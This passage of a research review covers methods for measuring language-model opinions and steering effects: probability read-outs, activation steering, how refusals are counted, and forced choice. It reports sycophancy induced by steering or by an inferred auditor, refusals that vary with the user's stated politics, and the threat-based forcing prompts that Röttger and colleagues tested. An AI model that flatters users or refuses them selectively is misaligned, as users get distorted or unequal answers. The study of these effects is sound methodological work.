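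Averaging the log-probabilities matters because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, which penalizes long answers. Suppose "agree" is a single token with a probability of 0.30, and "strongly agree" is two tokens with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.90. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.30 for "agree" and 0.18 for "strongly agree", so "agree" gets 62.5 percent of the total. Averaging the log-probabilities is equivalent to taking geometric means, which are 0.30 and 0.42, so "agree" gets only 41 percent. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the log-probabilities without averaging, while *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) averages them.

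With generated answers, the researcher samples many replies and counts:

share of option o = replies that name o / replies that name any option

In restricted generation, the software removes every token that could not lead to a valid answer and rescales the rest at each step:

new P(token) = P(token) / sum of P over the allowed tokens

The output is then always a valid option, including when the model would otherwise have declined or written something else.

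| Read-out | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | The probability of each label at the start of the reply |
| Whole-answer scoring | The probability of every token in a text that the researcher supplies |
| Generated answers | Ordinary replies and a way to code them |
| Restricted generation | Control over which tokens the model may output |

Models with downloadable weights allow all four methods, but commercial services can be more restrictive. *Survey Response Generation* notes that OpenAI's programming interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely option may get no probability at all. The checks that Guo and colleagues propose need the probability of chosen tokens at a chosen position, so they exclude models available only through a company's interface. A provider can also change what its interface returns, which makes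 results based on probabilities harder to repeat.

Researchers who can get first-token probabilities have good reason to use them, because they require only one query per question and have no sampling noise. If a model picks "agree" half the time, the share in 25 sampled replies has a standard error of 10 percentage points, while many steering effects are only a few points. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,500 replies per question.

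Probabilities can also show an effect of steering that a single reply does not. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, altered a model's activations to steer it toward immediate rewards, then asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The steered model's reply was to wait, but at the word that determined the choice, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have gone the other way. Without steering, "latter" had a probability of 0.31 and "immediate" was not among the ten most likely words.

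### When the reply does not begin with a label

Rescaling discards the probability that falls outside the labels. This does little harm if the model nearly always begins with a label, but models trained for conversation often begin with "Sure" or a refusal.

A model answering a question with two options, A and C, might begin 95 percent of its replies with "Sure" and the other 5 percent with a letter. That letter is C 80 percent of the time, but the replies that begin with "Sure" go on to name A 90 percent of the time. Comparing the first-token probabilities of the two letters would then give C 80 percent, even though 86.5 percent of the written replies name A.

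Now suppose a persona prompt only makes the model more direct, so that 95 percent of its replies begin with a letter and everything else stays the same. The first-token result is still 80 percent for C, so the persona appears to have had no effect. But in the written replies, the share choosing A falls from 86.5 to 23.5 percent. A persona can change how a model opens its replies as well as what it favors, and first-token probabilities do not measure the first kind of change.

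Guo and colleagues found an extreme case in current open-weight models, though they were studying forecasts rather than opinions. They quoted a multiple-choice reading question in the prompt and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one example, Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on "A", its answer to the quoted question, and only about 5 × 10⁻¹² of the total on the five permitted numbers combined.

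Rescaling those five probabilities still produced a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, the forecasts were no better than chance at separating questions the reader answered correctly from those it got wrong. Their average AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was 0.493. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.615. The opening phrase that Durmus and colleagues put into many of their prompts works the same way. Survey prompts that ask how a group would answer could have the same problem, since they also put a question with its own options inside a different request.

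A very low total probability on the labels is a warning sign, but the result may still be useful. Guo and colleagues also examined software that asks a model whether its own answer to a trivia question is true. The words "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability. Comparing their probabilities still separated correct from incorrect answers well, with an average AUC of 0.860.

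First-token probabilities also cannot distinguish between options that begin with the same token. "Strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" may share a first token, as do "1" and "10" on a ten-point scale if the model's tokenizer splits "10" into "1" and "0". In a different rating task, Guo and colleagues put a space before each option, which raised the options' total probability on Qwen3-4B from about 0.00001 to 0.994. However, all five options then began with the same space token, so their scores were identical.

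### Mismatch on opinion questions

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often a model's most probable first-token label differs from the option it names in its text when the prompt is the same. They put 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues to six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral-7B, and Mixtral. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in different orders. The researchers counted refusal as an answer for both the label and the text.

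The chosen option was hard to find in the text. Simple string matching agreed with human coders on 55 percent of replies, so the researchers trained a classifier on hand-coded examples, and this raised agreement to 99 percent.

For Llama2-7b-Chat, the option with the highest first-token probability differed from the generated answer on 66.2 percent of questions. This mismatch rate fell with model size, to 13.3 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version, and was generally lower for the Mistral models than for the Llama models. Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch, but a considerable part remained when they were excluded. The rates compare only the top choice under each method, so they do not measure how far apart the full distributions were.

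Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch between first-token choices and written answers for five of the six models. Showing them an example of the format often increased it. The example contained placeholder options and ended in "Answer: C". With this example in the prompt, the largest Llama 2 model had C as its most probable first token about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent when the prompt only asked for a letter first, though its written answers were spread more evenly. Replacing "C" in the example with "A/B/C" moved both the first-token choices and the written answers toward A and B.

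An example with no political content was enough to shift a model toward a letter, which strengthens the earlier doubt about Santurkar and colleagues' QA prompt.

In the follow-up *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether written answers are also more stable by shuffling the options in MMLU exam questions. The table shows the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when a model always picks the same option text and rises as its choices vary more.

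| Model | Mismatch between read-outs | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

Answers read from the generated text were more stable than answers read from first-token probabilities where the two often disagreed. The choice of method made no difference for the model that usually began its responses with an answer letter. Gemma's accuracy was 50.8 percent when measured from its text and 30.2 percent when measured from its first tokens.

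Part of the problem was that the Llama models began their answers with a space and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". Wang and colleagues therefore tried reading the second token for Llama and the third for Gemma. This helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable, so token position explains only part of the gap. For the two models with mismatch above 50 percent, the written answers also favored particular letters less than the first-token probabilities did, even after those probabilities were statistically corrected for that preference.

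These models all date from 2023 and early 2024, so their mismatch rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the Qwen3 results show that the dependence on how a reply begins persists.

### Eight read-outs, four surveys

*Survey Response Generation* compares read-outs on a much larger scale, with 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models. The models come from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families and have 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two are Qwen 3 models that write out reasoning before they answer.

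Each prompt described a real survey respondent in sentences about traits such as age, religion, education and political views, and the model had to predict that person's answer. Three surveys asked about voting in the United States in 2016 (3 options), Germany in 2017 (9 options) and Germany in 2025 (10 options). The fourth part of the test used seven Pew questions on social and cultural change, with five ordered options.

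The researchers tested these eight read-outs:

- plain first-token probabilities;
- first-token probabilities when the software allows only tokens from the options;
- first-token probabilities after the words "My answer is";
- restricted choice, in which the model fills one valid option into a fixed template;
- restricted reasoning, in which the template has room for an explanation before the option;
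- a stated distribution, in which the model writes a percentage for every option;
- free text that the same model then codes as one option;
- free text that the same model then codes as percentages.

The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, relative to plain first-token probabilities. These figures come from regressions that control for the model and the format of the options. The last column uses Fleiss's kappa to show how well the answers of the 32- to 70-billion-parameter models agreed when the researchers reversed the options or replaced their full text with letters. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

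| Read-out | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | Pew items | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | – | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| First token, options only | +6.0 | +13.8 | −7.3 | −2.9 | 0.53 |
| First token after "My answer is" | +0.9 | +14.2 | −3.9 | −2.2 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | +10.2 | +29.8 | +11.6 | +0.6 | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | +11.0 | +28.9 | +5.5 | +3.0 | 0.69 |
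| Stated distribution | +7.9 | +28.8 | +10.5 | +0.1 | 0.60 |
| Coded free text, one option | +10.0 | +26.6 | +7.6 | +1.9 | 0.76 |
| Coded free text, percentages | +9.6 | +26.3 | +6.1 | +1.0 | 0.69 |

Of the read-out methods, only restricted choice had a statistically significant advantage on all three voting questions. Coding free text gave similar agreement across formats but took far more computing time.

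Much of the apparent gain of almost 30 points on the German 2017 vote may come from getting a usable answer at all. The researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, and first-token methods produced more of them, especially with small models and reasoning models. In the regression's reference case, Llama 8B with the options written out in full, first-token probabilities had an estimated accuracy of 8.8 percent, below the 11 percent expected from random guessing among nine options.

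On the Pew items, the choice of read-out hardly affected accuracy, and only restricted reasoning produced a significant gain. Estimated accuracy in the reference case was 20.4 percent, about the same as guessing among five options. The personas evidently contained little information that helped the models predict these attitudes, so the better read-outs had little room to improve accuracy.

Alignment scores depend on group distributions, not individual accuracy, and the results for these distributions are more mixed. The researchers averaged the simulated answers within groups, such as women or residents of one state, and left out settings with more than 10 percent invalid answers. For the voting questions they used total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. Restricted choice reduced this distance by 0.17 on the German 2017 vote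 and by 0.29 on the 2025 vote. But on the US vote, restricted reasoning and coded free text did significantly worse than first-token probabilities, by 0.06 and 0.07. On the Pew items, restricted choice was slightly but significantly worse, with a Wasserstein distance 0.012 higher than a baseline of 0.070.

The researchers advise against all three first-token methods. Their voting results support that advice well for predicting individuals, but the case is weaker for group scores on Pew questions, the kind OpinionQA made popular. Of the seven alternatives, only stated distributions came closer to the human groups on all four surveys, and the improvement was significant on three.

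The agreement figures are a stronger reason to avoid plain first-token probabilities with large models. An agreement of 0.27 means reversing or relabeling the options often changed the predicted answer for the same simulated person. The ranking was different in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, where agreement was 0.34 for first-token probabilities and 0.18 for restricted choice. Restricted generation therefore does not make a very small model reliable.

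The researchers suggest that restricted generation works well because it resembles the tasks in a model's instruction training. A template may also make an option the natural next thing to write. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the words "My answer is" do something similar but helped much less.

All of these results are about predicting human answers. The researchers state that this goal differs from evaluating the model itself, and they leave open whether the read-outs would rank the same way for that purpose. Every prompt contained a persona, so the study measures how accurate the steered answers were but not how much the persona changed them.

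### Answer letters in activation steering

Researchers who steer a model through its activations often measure success by the probability the model assigns to the letter A or B. In a common method, contrastive activation addition, they show the model many questions twice, once with the letter of the answer they want and once with the letter of the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations, and researchers add a multiple of it to the model's activations when it answers new questions.

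Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, score the result with the same logit difference that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* uses:

m = logit of the wanted letter − logit of the unwanted letter

If A and B are the only possible answers, the probability of the wanted letter is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). A steering effect of 2 can therefore change the probability by very different amounts. Raising m from −1 to 1 increases it from 27 to 73 percent, which would change many written answers. Raising m from 6 to 8 increases it from 99.8 to 99.97 percent, which would change almost none. The score also excludes every token other than the two letters, so it does not indicate whether the model would have begun its answer with either one.

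Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. On several datasets, almost half the questions moved in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that 29 to 43 percent of all samples moved the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt used to build the vector. The average score still rose, so the average alone does not show how often steering fails.

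Part of the variation came from the option letters. Tan and colleagues had balanced their data so that A and B were the wanted answer equally often, yet models were easier to steer when the wanted answer had a particular letter. The favored letter was B on one dataset about accepting correction and A on one about self-awareness. This bias affects the size of the change, so subtracting the unsteered score does not remove it. This is direct evidence that, at least for activation steering, the arrangement of the options alters the measured steering effect.

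Gao and colleagues tested more directly whether a steering vector promotes an answer's meaning or its letter. They used NormBank, a dataset that classifies behavior in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. They built the vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors, so that C might stand for normal. If steering toward "expected" still favored C, the vector was promoting the letter.

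With the original letters, steering raised the score of the wanted answer over its opposite by 4.63 on a log-probability scale, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. Under the five other letter assignments, the shift toward the original letters was still 3.00 to 4.13, while the shift toward the original meanings ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. A test that used only the original letters would therefore have greatly overstated the vector's control over the judgment.

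Further tests used the labels X/Y/Z and 1/2/3 and put the lines in different orders. The vectors' effect depended more on the label than on the position in the list, and it was weaker with the new labels. A component with 15 percent of the vector's squared length accounted for 96 percent of the letter effect.

In the tests that varied labels and line order, Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than labels, unlike the Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. On Social Chemistry 101, a different set of moral judgments, the four models on average followed meaning more than labels under every reassignment. With a vector averaged over all six letter assignments, only Mistral still followed labels more than meaning on NormBank, and only slightly.

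### From letters to written answers

Gao and colleagues also compared letter scores with open-ended replies, using published steering vectors for two Llama 2 models. Three language models rated the replies from 0 to 10 for the targeted behavior, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of human annotators on a sample of 180. The two scores have different units, and the researchers used stronger steering for the open-ended replies, so only the direction and significance of the changes are comparable.

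| Intended increase | Model | Change in letter score | Change in written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (not significant) |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (not significant) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 (not significant) | +1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (not significant) |

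The letter scores wrongly suggested that steering made both models refuse more, but the models' written replies did not show this increase. The scores also failed to detect a clear increase in sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the 7B model.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a similar split with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the steering strength on one set of two-option questions and tested it on another. The gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. On a 0 to 4 scale for open-ended replies, sycophancy rose as intended, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Negative steering lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering also lowered it, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. A single language model rated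 these replies, and Raj did not check its ratings against human ones. Still, both studies found that steering toward refusal raised letter scores but did not increase refusals in written text.

The gap also appears in a larger model. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, steered Llama 3.3 70B toward extraversion or introversion. Steering reliably changed which five of ten self-descriptions, such as "I make friends easily", the model picked. The researchers saw little effect in open-ended replies, although they judged these only by reading them. When they added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, steering no longer changed the model's selections either.

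Letter scores may be more reliable for comparing steering methods than for measuring how well any one method works. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) ranked several methods by multiple choice and again by GPT-4's ratings of open-ended replies. Steering with the average difference in activations came first on most datasets in both rankings. Letter scoring also does not require a language model as judge. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), whose main tests rely on such a judge, adds a test scored by answer letters to show that its conclusions do not depend on the judge's possible biases.

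Most of these steering comparisons change two things at once, switching from probabilities to text and removing the list of options. An example from Pres and colleagues suggests that removing the list can matter more. They steered a model to accept changes to its own programming, then asked it to authorize a more formal tone. With two options listed, the model wrote "(A) Yes, I authorize this change". Without them, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. Reading the model's written answer to the multiple-choice question instead of the letter probabilities would not have exposed this failure, because that answer also showed the steering working.

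## Refusals and neutral answers

When the steered model replied that it could not change its tone without authorization, it chose none of the options a survey would list. A researcher scoring such a reply has to leave it out, assign it a number or count it separately. This choice can determine whether the steering appears to have worked, because steering often changes how frequently a model declines to answer.

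### What counts as a non-answer

An explicit refusal, such as "I don't take sides on abortion", is easy to recognize. Hedged text, in which the model describes both sides and endorses neither, is harder to classify. Some output is unreadable because it is empty or the software cannot find an option in it. Choosing a neutral option, such as "neither agree nor disagree", counts as answering because the questionnaire offers that option. Survey data also contain a "refused" category, which normally records that a person declined the question. If the prompt lists "refused" as an option, as in Santurkar and colleagues' gun question, a model that picks it has followed the instructions.

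Measured refusal rates depend heavily on how hedged replies are classified. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) had scripted users reveal their politics to six AI systems over several turns and then ask a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal. Two language models sorted the replies. They counted "I think both sides have real merit" as a position, because the system presented it as its own view, but counted a reply that set out each side's arguments without endorsing any as a refusal. By this standard, five of the six systems refused the abortion question 76 to 100 percent of the time. Earlier audits found few refusals because they counted only explicit ones.

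Timoneda also hand-coded 700 replies from an earlier GPT model on a scale from 0 (abortion illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The two judges excluded 555 of them, nearly all as refusals. Timoneda had scored 347 of the excluded replies at 5, 203 at 6 and five at 7, so by the hand-coding more than a third leaned slightly toward legal abortion. Hedged replies are not always centrist, so both dropping them and scoring them as the midpoint call for caution.

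### How studies handle non-answers

The most common way to handle non-answers is to drop them. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) removes "don't know" and "refused" from the survey data for each question, then rescales the remaining shares to add up to one. This has the same effect as spreading the non-answers over the options in proportion to the answers people did give. Dropping non-answers therefore assumes that people who declined would have answered like everyone else. Spreading non-answers evenly over the options would flatten the distribution, which can raise the alignment score by itself.

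Studies also differ on which responses they exclude. *SCBO* (2026) removes refusals but keeps neutral positions as valid answers. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reduces some of its survey answers to "yes" or "no" and discards the neutral ones.

Some studies exclude whole questions or models because of refusals. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) leaves out every question that at least one model refused completely. These included the two questions that European survey respondents declined most often, which asked about their own left-right position (14.9 percent declined) and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment (13.2 percent). The rule removed some of the most sensitive questions for every model, including those that answered them. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) leaves out models that would not give percentages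 for a candidate's favorability, and warns that the remaining models may be unusually willing to make confident forecasts.

Researchers can also retry prompts that a model refuses. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) resubmitted prompts about a user's politics up to five times when the reply contained no usable rating. If a model declines a prompt half the time, six attempts will leave only 1.6 percent of such prompts unanswered. The data then look nearly complete, although a user would be refused half the time. For a single question, retrying gives the same result as dropping refusals, apart from sampling noise, because both methods keep only replies that contain an answer. Retrying does, however, keep often-refused questions in the overall average. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also report how often each model refused on the first attempt, which retrying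 would otherwise hide.

Scoring a non-answer as the midpoint treats declining to answer as a moderate opinion. Studies of people sometimes score only one kind of non-answer this way. For example, *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, gives "don't know" the median value on most scales but treats refusals as missing.

The remaining approach is to report non-answers separately. Santurkar and colleagues compute the probability of "refused" as a share of the total probability of all the listed options and compare it with the human refusal rate. *When Synthetic Users Fail* excludes invalid outputs from its main accuracy figures, then recalculates them with each invalid output counted as a failed prediction.

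### One persona, three steering effects

Suppose a researcher puts a statement to a model 100 times without steering and 100 times with a persona prompt. The researcher scores "agree" as 100, "disagree" as 0 and a refusal as 50, then averages the scores for each condition.

| | Unsteered | Steered | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 60 | 5 | |
| Agree | 30 | 70 | |
| Disagree | 10 | 25 | |
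| Agreement, refusals dropped | 75.0% | 73.7% | −1.3 points |
| Agreement, all replies counted | 30% | 70% | +40 points |
| Mean score, refusals as midpoint | 60 | 72.5 | +12.5 points |

The persona mainly made the model answer more often. It produced 55 more answers, 40 agreeing and 15 disagreeing, which is almost the same split as before. When all replies are counted, the persona seems to push the model strongly toward agreement, but disagreeing answers increased by a slightly larger percentage.

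Dropping refusals is often reasonable when the aim is to predict questionnaire answers, because researchers usually remove them from the human data too. But a description of the model's behavior has to include both the 55-point fall in refusals and the nearly unchanged balance of answers, and no single number in the table measures both.

A researcher can also calculate limits on the effect of steering without guessing the missing answers. Unsteered agreement would be 90 percent if all 60 refusals had been agreement and 30 percent if none had been. By the same calculation, steered agreement would be between 70 and 75 percent, so the true effect could be anything from −20 to +45 points. The range is wide because the model refused so often without steering.

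The midpoint rule can also hide a real change. If a model refuses 90 times out of 100 and its other ten answers all switch from "disagree" to "agree", the mean score rises only from 45 to 55.

Timoneda's data contain examples of both problems. The table below shows how far the systems' answers moved toward the user's side, on a scale of 0 to 10, for each step on a five-step scale of user identity. These users stated their own views rather than asking the system to play a role, but the same counting problem arises with a persona prompt.

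| System and topic | Refused | Refusals dropped | Refusals as midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, abortion | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, abortion | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.3, abortion | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, abortion | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Grok 4.3, Catalan independence | 70% | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4 31B, climate change | 16% | 0.20 | 0.69 |

On abortion, DeepSeek adapts to the user about twice as much as GPT-5.5 when refusals are dropped, but about half as much when they are scored as 5. On climate change, scoring refusals as 5 instead makes Gemma seem to agree with skeptics more than it did. Gemma's answers changed little with the user's views, but it refused climate skeptics more often than other users, so the 5s add low values at the skeptical end.

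The two rules give almost the same result for Grok on Catalan independence, but this is not reassuring because Grok answered strongly unionist users 56 percent of the time and strongly pro-independence users 5 percent. The figure that drops refusals therefore compares two sets of answers that were selected very differently.

Timoneda also used Lee bounds, which allow for this kind of selection. The method assumes that moving from one type of user to the other can add answers but not remove them. It trims the surplus answers from the group that received more, once from the top of the scale and once from the bottom, and compares the rest with the other group. On abortion, DeepSeek answered strongly liberal users 26 percent of the time and strongly conservative ones 16 percent, so Timoneda trimmed 40 percent of the answers to liberals. The difference between the two groups stayed between 7.8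 and 8.4 points. If the assumption holds, this is strong evidence that DeepSeek adapted its position. For Claude, the clearer finding is that it answered strong conservatives seven times as often as strong liberals. Its bounds run from −0.4 to 4.6 points, so the difference in its answers could be zero.

### When non-answers depend on the user's politics

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues gave language models a short biography of the user, followed by questions from national election surveys. The biographies covered 2,700 profiles that varied in ideology, race, gender, age and education. Most of the open-weight models refused less than 1 percent of these prompts on the first attempt, but three models refused often, and their refusals depended on the user's stated ideology.

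| Model | All users | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused on only 5.4 percent of first attempts, but even after retries, only 59 percent of its biography prompts produced a usable rating. Most of the replies without a rating were overviews of the issue, and raising the token limit from 15 to 150 did not help. Ratings were missing for 47 percent of conservative profiles and 37 percent of liberal ones. Counting only explicit refusals would have missed most of this problem.

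If a model refuses one group more often than another, the groups' average scores can differ even when the answers it does give don't depend on the group. Suppose a model's average answer is 4 on abortion and 3 on Ukraine, whatever the user's politics, but it declines half the abortion questions from conservatives. If the survey has the same number of questions on each topic, the average is 3.50 for liberals and 3.33 for conservatives, only because a smaller share of the answers to conservatives are about abortion. This concern is realistic for Claude Haiku 5.5, which at first refused 72 percent of abortion prompts but only 2.5 percent of those about Ukraine.

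Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recalculated the gap between liberal and conservative profiles using only the combinations of question and profile that a model had answered for liberal, neutral and conservative versions of the same user. For Claude Haiku 5.5, 77.7 percent of the combinations remained, and the gap fell from 0.615 to 0.580 on a five-point scale. For Llama 4 Scout, it fell from 1.121 to 1.081. For Llama 3.1 8B, it barely changed, from 0.468 to 0.460, although only about two-thirds of the combinations remained. Gemini's gap fell from 1.06 to 0.90, and the researchers excluded that model from their biography results.

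The check removes the problem of comparing different questions, but it can't show what the model would have said where it declined. Claude's gap was 0.551 when the researchers scored its remaining non-answers as neutral. Among the answers they obtained only by retrying, the gap was 0.472, which suggests that the answers still missing might also show a smaller gap. If every missing answer took its least favorable value, the gap would be −0.045, so the data don't strictly guarantee even its direction. That case is very unlikely, and the other estimates are all in the same direction. For Llama 4 Scout, the gap stays above 0.76 even under the worst assumption.

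The midpoint rule distorted the results little here because only about 12 percent of Claude Haiku's biography answers were missing after the retries. In Timoneda's abortion data, 92 percent of Claude Opus's answers were refusals, and the same rule almost eliminated the effect.

Other forms of steering also change the rate of non-answers, sometimes lowering it and sometimes raising it. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku often failed to answer when the prompt gave them no motivation, whereas Claude 3 Haiku failed only when the prompt gave it a partisan motivation. Williams and colleagues found more invalid responses from OpinionGPT, their fine-tuned model, than from persona prompts on the same base model. OpinionGPT's rate also varied much more between demographic groups. Both methods had higher rates of invalid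 responses than the human non-response rate in the World Values Survey, and invalid responses were particularly common on questions with numeric options. Some of these gaps may therefore reflect trouble with the answer format rather than reluctance to give an opinion.

### Neutral answers and room to move

Requiring a label for every question leaves few missing answers, but a model can still avoid taking sides by choosing the neutral option. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) used this format with seven commercial models in May 2026: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. The models answered 70 items similar to those in the Political Compass Test, using one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

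Each model answered without a persona and with each of 12 personas. The personas were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially authoritarian or socially libertarian, each at three levels of intensity. Each was a paragraph of 70 to 250 words that described the beliefs assigned to the model. Ten repetitions produced 63,700 answers, which the researchers converted into positions on scales from 0 to 100.

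Persona framing explained 88 percent of the variance on the economic axis and 93 percent on the axis from progress to tradition. Differences between the models' overall averages explained 2.5 and 0.7 percent, and differences in how the models responded to particular personas explained 8.4 and 5.1 percent. Personas explained so much partly because Bućan and colleagues wrote them to span the ideological range, as they acknowledge, and milder personas would have explained less.

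Without a persona, 37.9 percent of the answers were neutral. This fell to 1.9 percent under the most extreme left-economic persona and below 1 percent under the authoritarian and libertarian extremes. Some of the measured movement therefore came from models taking sides on items they had previously answered neutrally. For example, a model that scores 0 (neutral) on 40 percent of items and 1 on the rest averages 0.6. If a persona makes it score 1 on the neutral items too, its average rises to 1.0, although its answers to the other items have not changed.

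The unsteered neutral rate ranged from 6.4 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 81.6 percent for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. Bućan and colleagues point out that a model that often abstains at baseline has more room to commit under a persona. On an item scored from −2 to 2, a neutral model can move two points toward "strongly agree", whereas a model that already agrees can move only one. In the other direction, the agreeing model can move three points and the neutral one two. The neutral model therefore has more room only compared with models that already lean toward the persona's position. Over two opposite personas, both models have four points of room in total.

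Qwen moved 33.3 points on average across the personas and Gemini moved 26.5, which fits the idea that neutral models move more. But the personas pushed in opposite directions, so the effect of extra room to move on one side should largely cancel out in the average. This limits how much the argument about room can explain. Neutral answers may also be easier to change than committed ones, but the study does not test this separately.

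Starting position matters more when comparing directions. Six of the seven models started on the economic left, and all seven started on the progressive side. The most extreme right-wing persona moved them 52.0 points on average, and the most extreme left-wing one moved them 37.8. But the left-wing persona left them closer to its target, 7.9 points away compared with 11.5 for the right-wing persona. The models moved further to the right because they started further from that target, not because right-wing instructions were more effective. Distance doesn't fully explain the results on the social axis, where the authoritarian persona moved the models further than the libertarian one (49.3 points against 25.5) and also brought them closer to its target.

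Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found a similar pattern when they told six models that the person asking was a conservative Republican. Models that started further left moved further right (a correlation of 0.80). When told the person was a progressive Democrat, the models that started furthest left moved least. Limited room on a scale would produce this pattern, but six models is a small sample.

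An apparently neutral answer can also be a technical failure. Bućan and colleagues found that their original software had recorded unreadable replies as "neutral". They fixed this, retried failed prompts once and treated any remaining failures as missing data. The error had changed their main results by at most 0.124 percentage points, because very few replies had failed. With a model like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the biography test, the same error would have wrongly marked about 40 percent of the data as neutral.

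Requiring models to choose a label might itself have suppressed refusals. Bućan and colleagues tested this in a pilot that explicitly allowed DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 to answer "REFUSE" under three extreme personas. It did so in 5 of 420 answers (1.19 percent), which is evidence against a large suppression effect, at least for that model under those personas. The pilot did not include an unsteered condition, where a model has no role to play and may be more likely to decline. In two other pilots with all seven models, all nine missing answers came from Claude's unsteered runs, and seven of them were refusals. The count is small, but it suggests that offering a way to decline is more important in the unsteered baseline than in runs with a persona.

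## Forced choice and free text

Free text lets a model give answers that no list of labels would contain, even a list with a "REFUSE" option. Asked whether the rich pay too much tax, for example, a model can agree about income tax and disagree about inheritance tax, lay out both sides, or reply that it depends on what the money is for. To score these replies, a person or a program has to decide which survey option each one is closest to (free-text coding), which introduces errors of its own.

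A study that compares forced choice with free text changes both how the model can answer and how the researcher reads the answer. It often changes the request too, because "pick an option" and "write a blog post" are different tasks.

### What forcing does

The criticism of forced choice in opinion tests goes back largely to Röttger and colleagues. They searched for every study up to February 2024 that had given the Political Compass Test to a language model, and found that 10 of the 12 used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. They then put the test's 62 propositions to ten models, first with the four options alone and then with one of four forcing instructions added:

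- answer only with the label;
- pick one of the four options, and answer only with the label;
- the same, "or I will lose my job";
- the same, with the further threat that the user's grandmother will die.

An answer counted as valid if it chose a single option.

| Model | Valid answers without forcing | Effect of the forcing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 75.8% | Always valid, under all four |
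| Llama 2 13B | 45.2% | Complied with the first two, stopped complying when the threats began |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.5% | The same |
| GPT-3.5, newer version | 1 answer in 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| GPT-4, both versions | None | Few or no valid answers under any of them |

Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid answers from the unforced runs. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion, but only 6 were outright refusals. The model argued for both sides in 63 and for one side in 22, so discarding the invalid answers would also have discarded some that favored one side.

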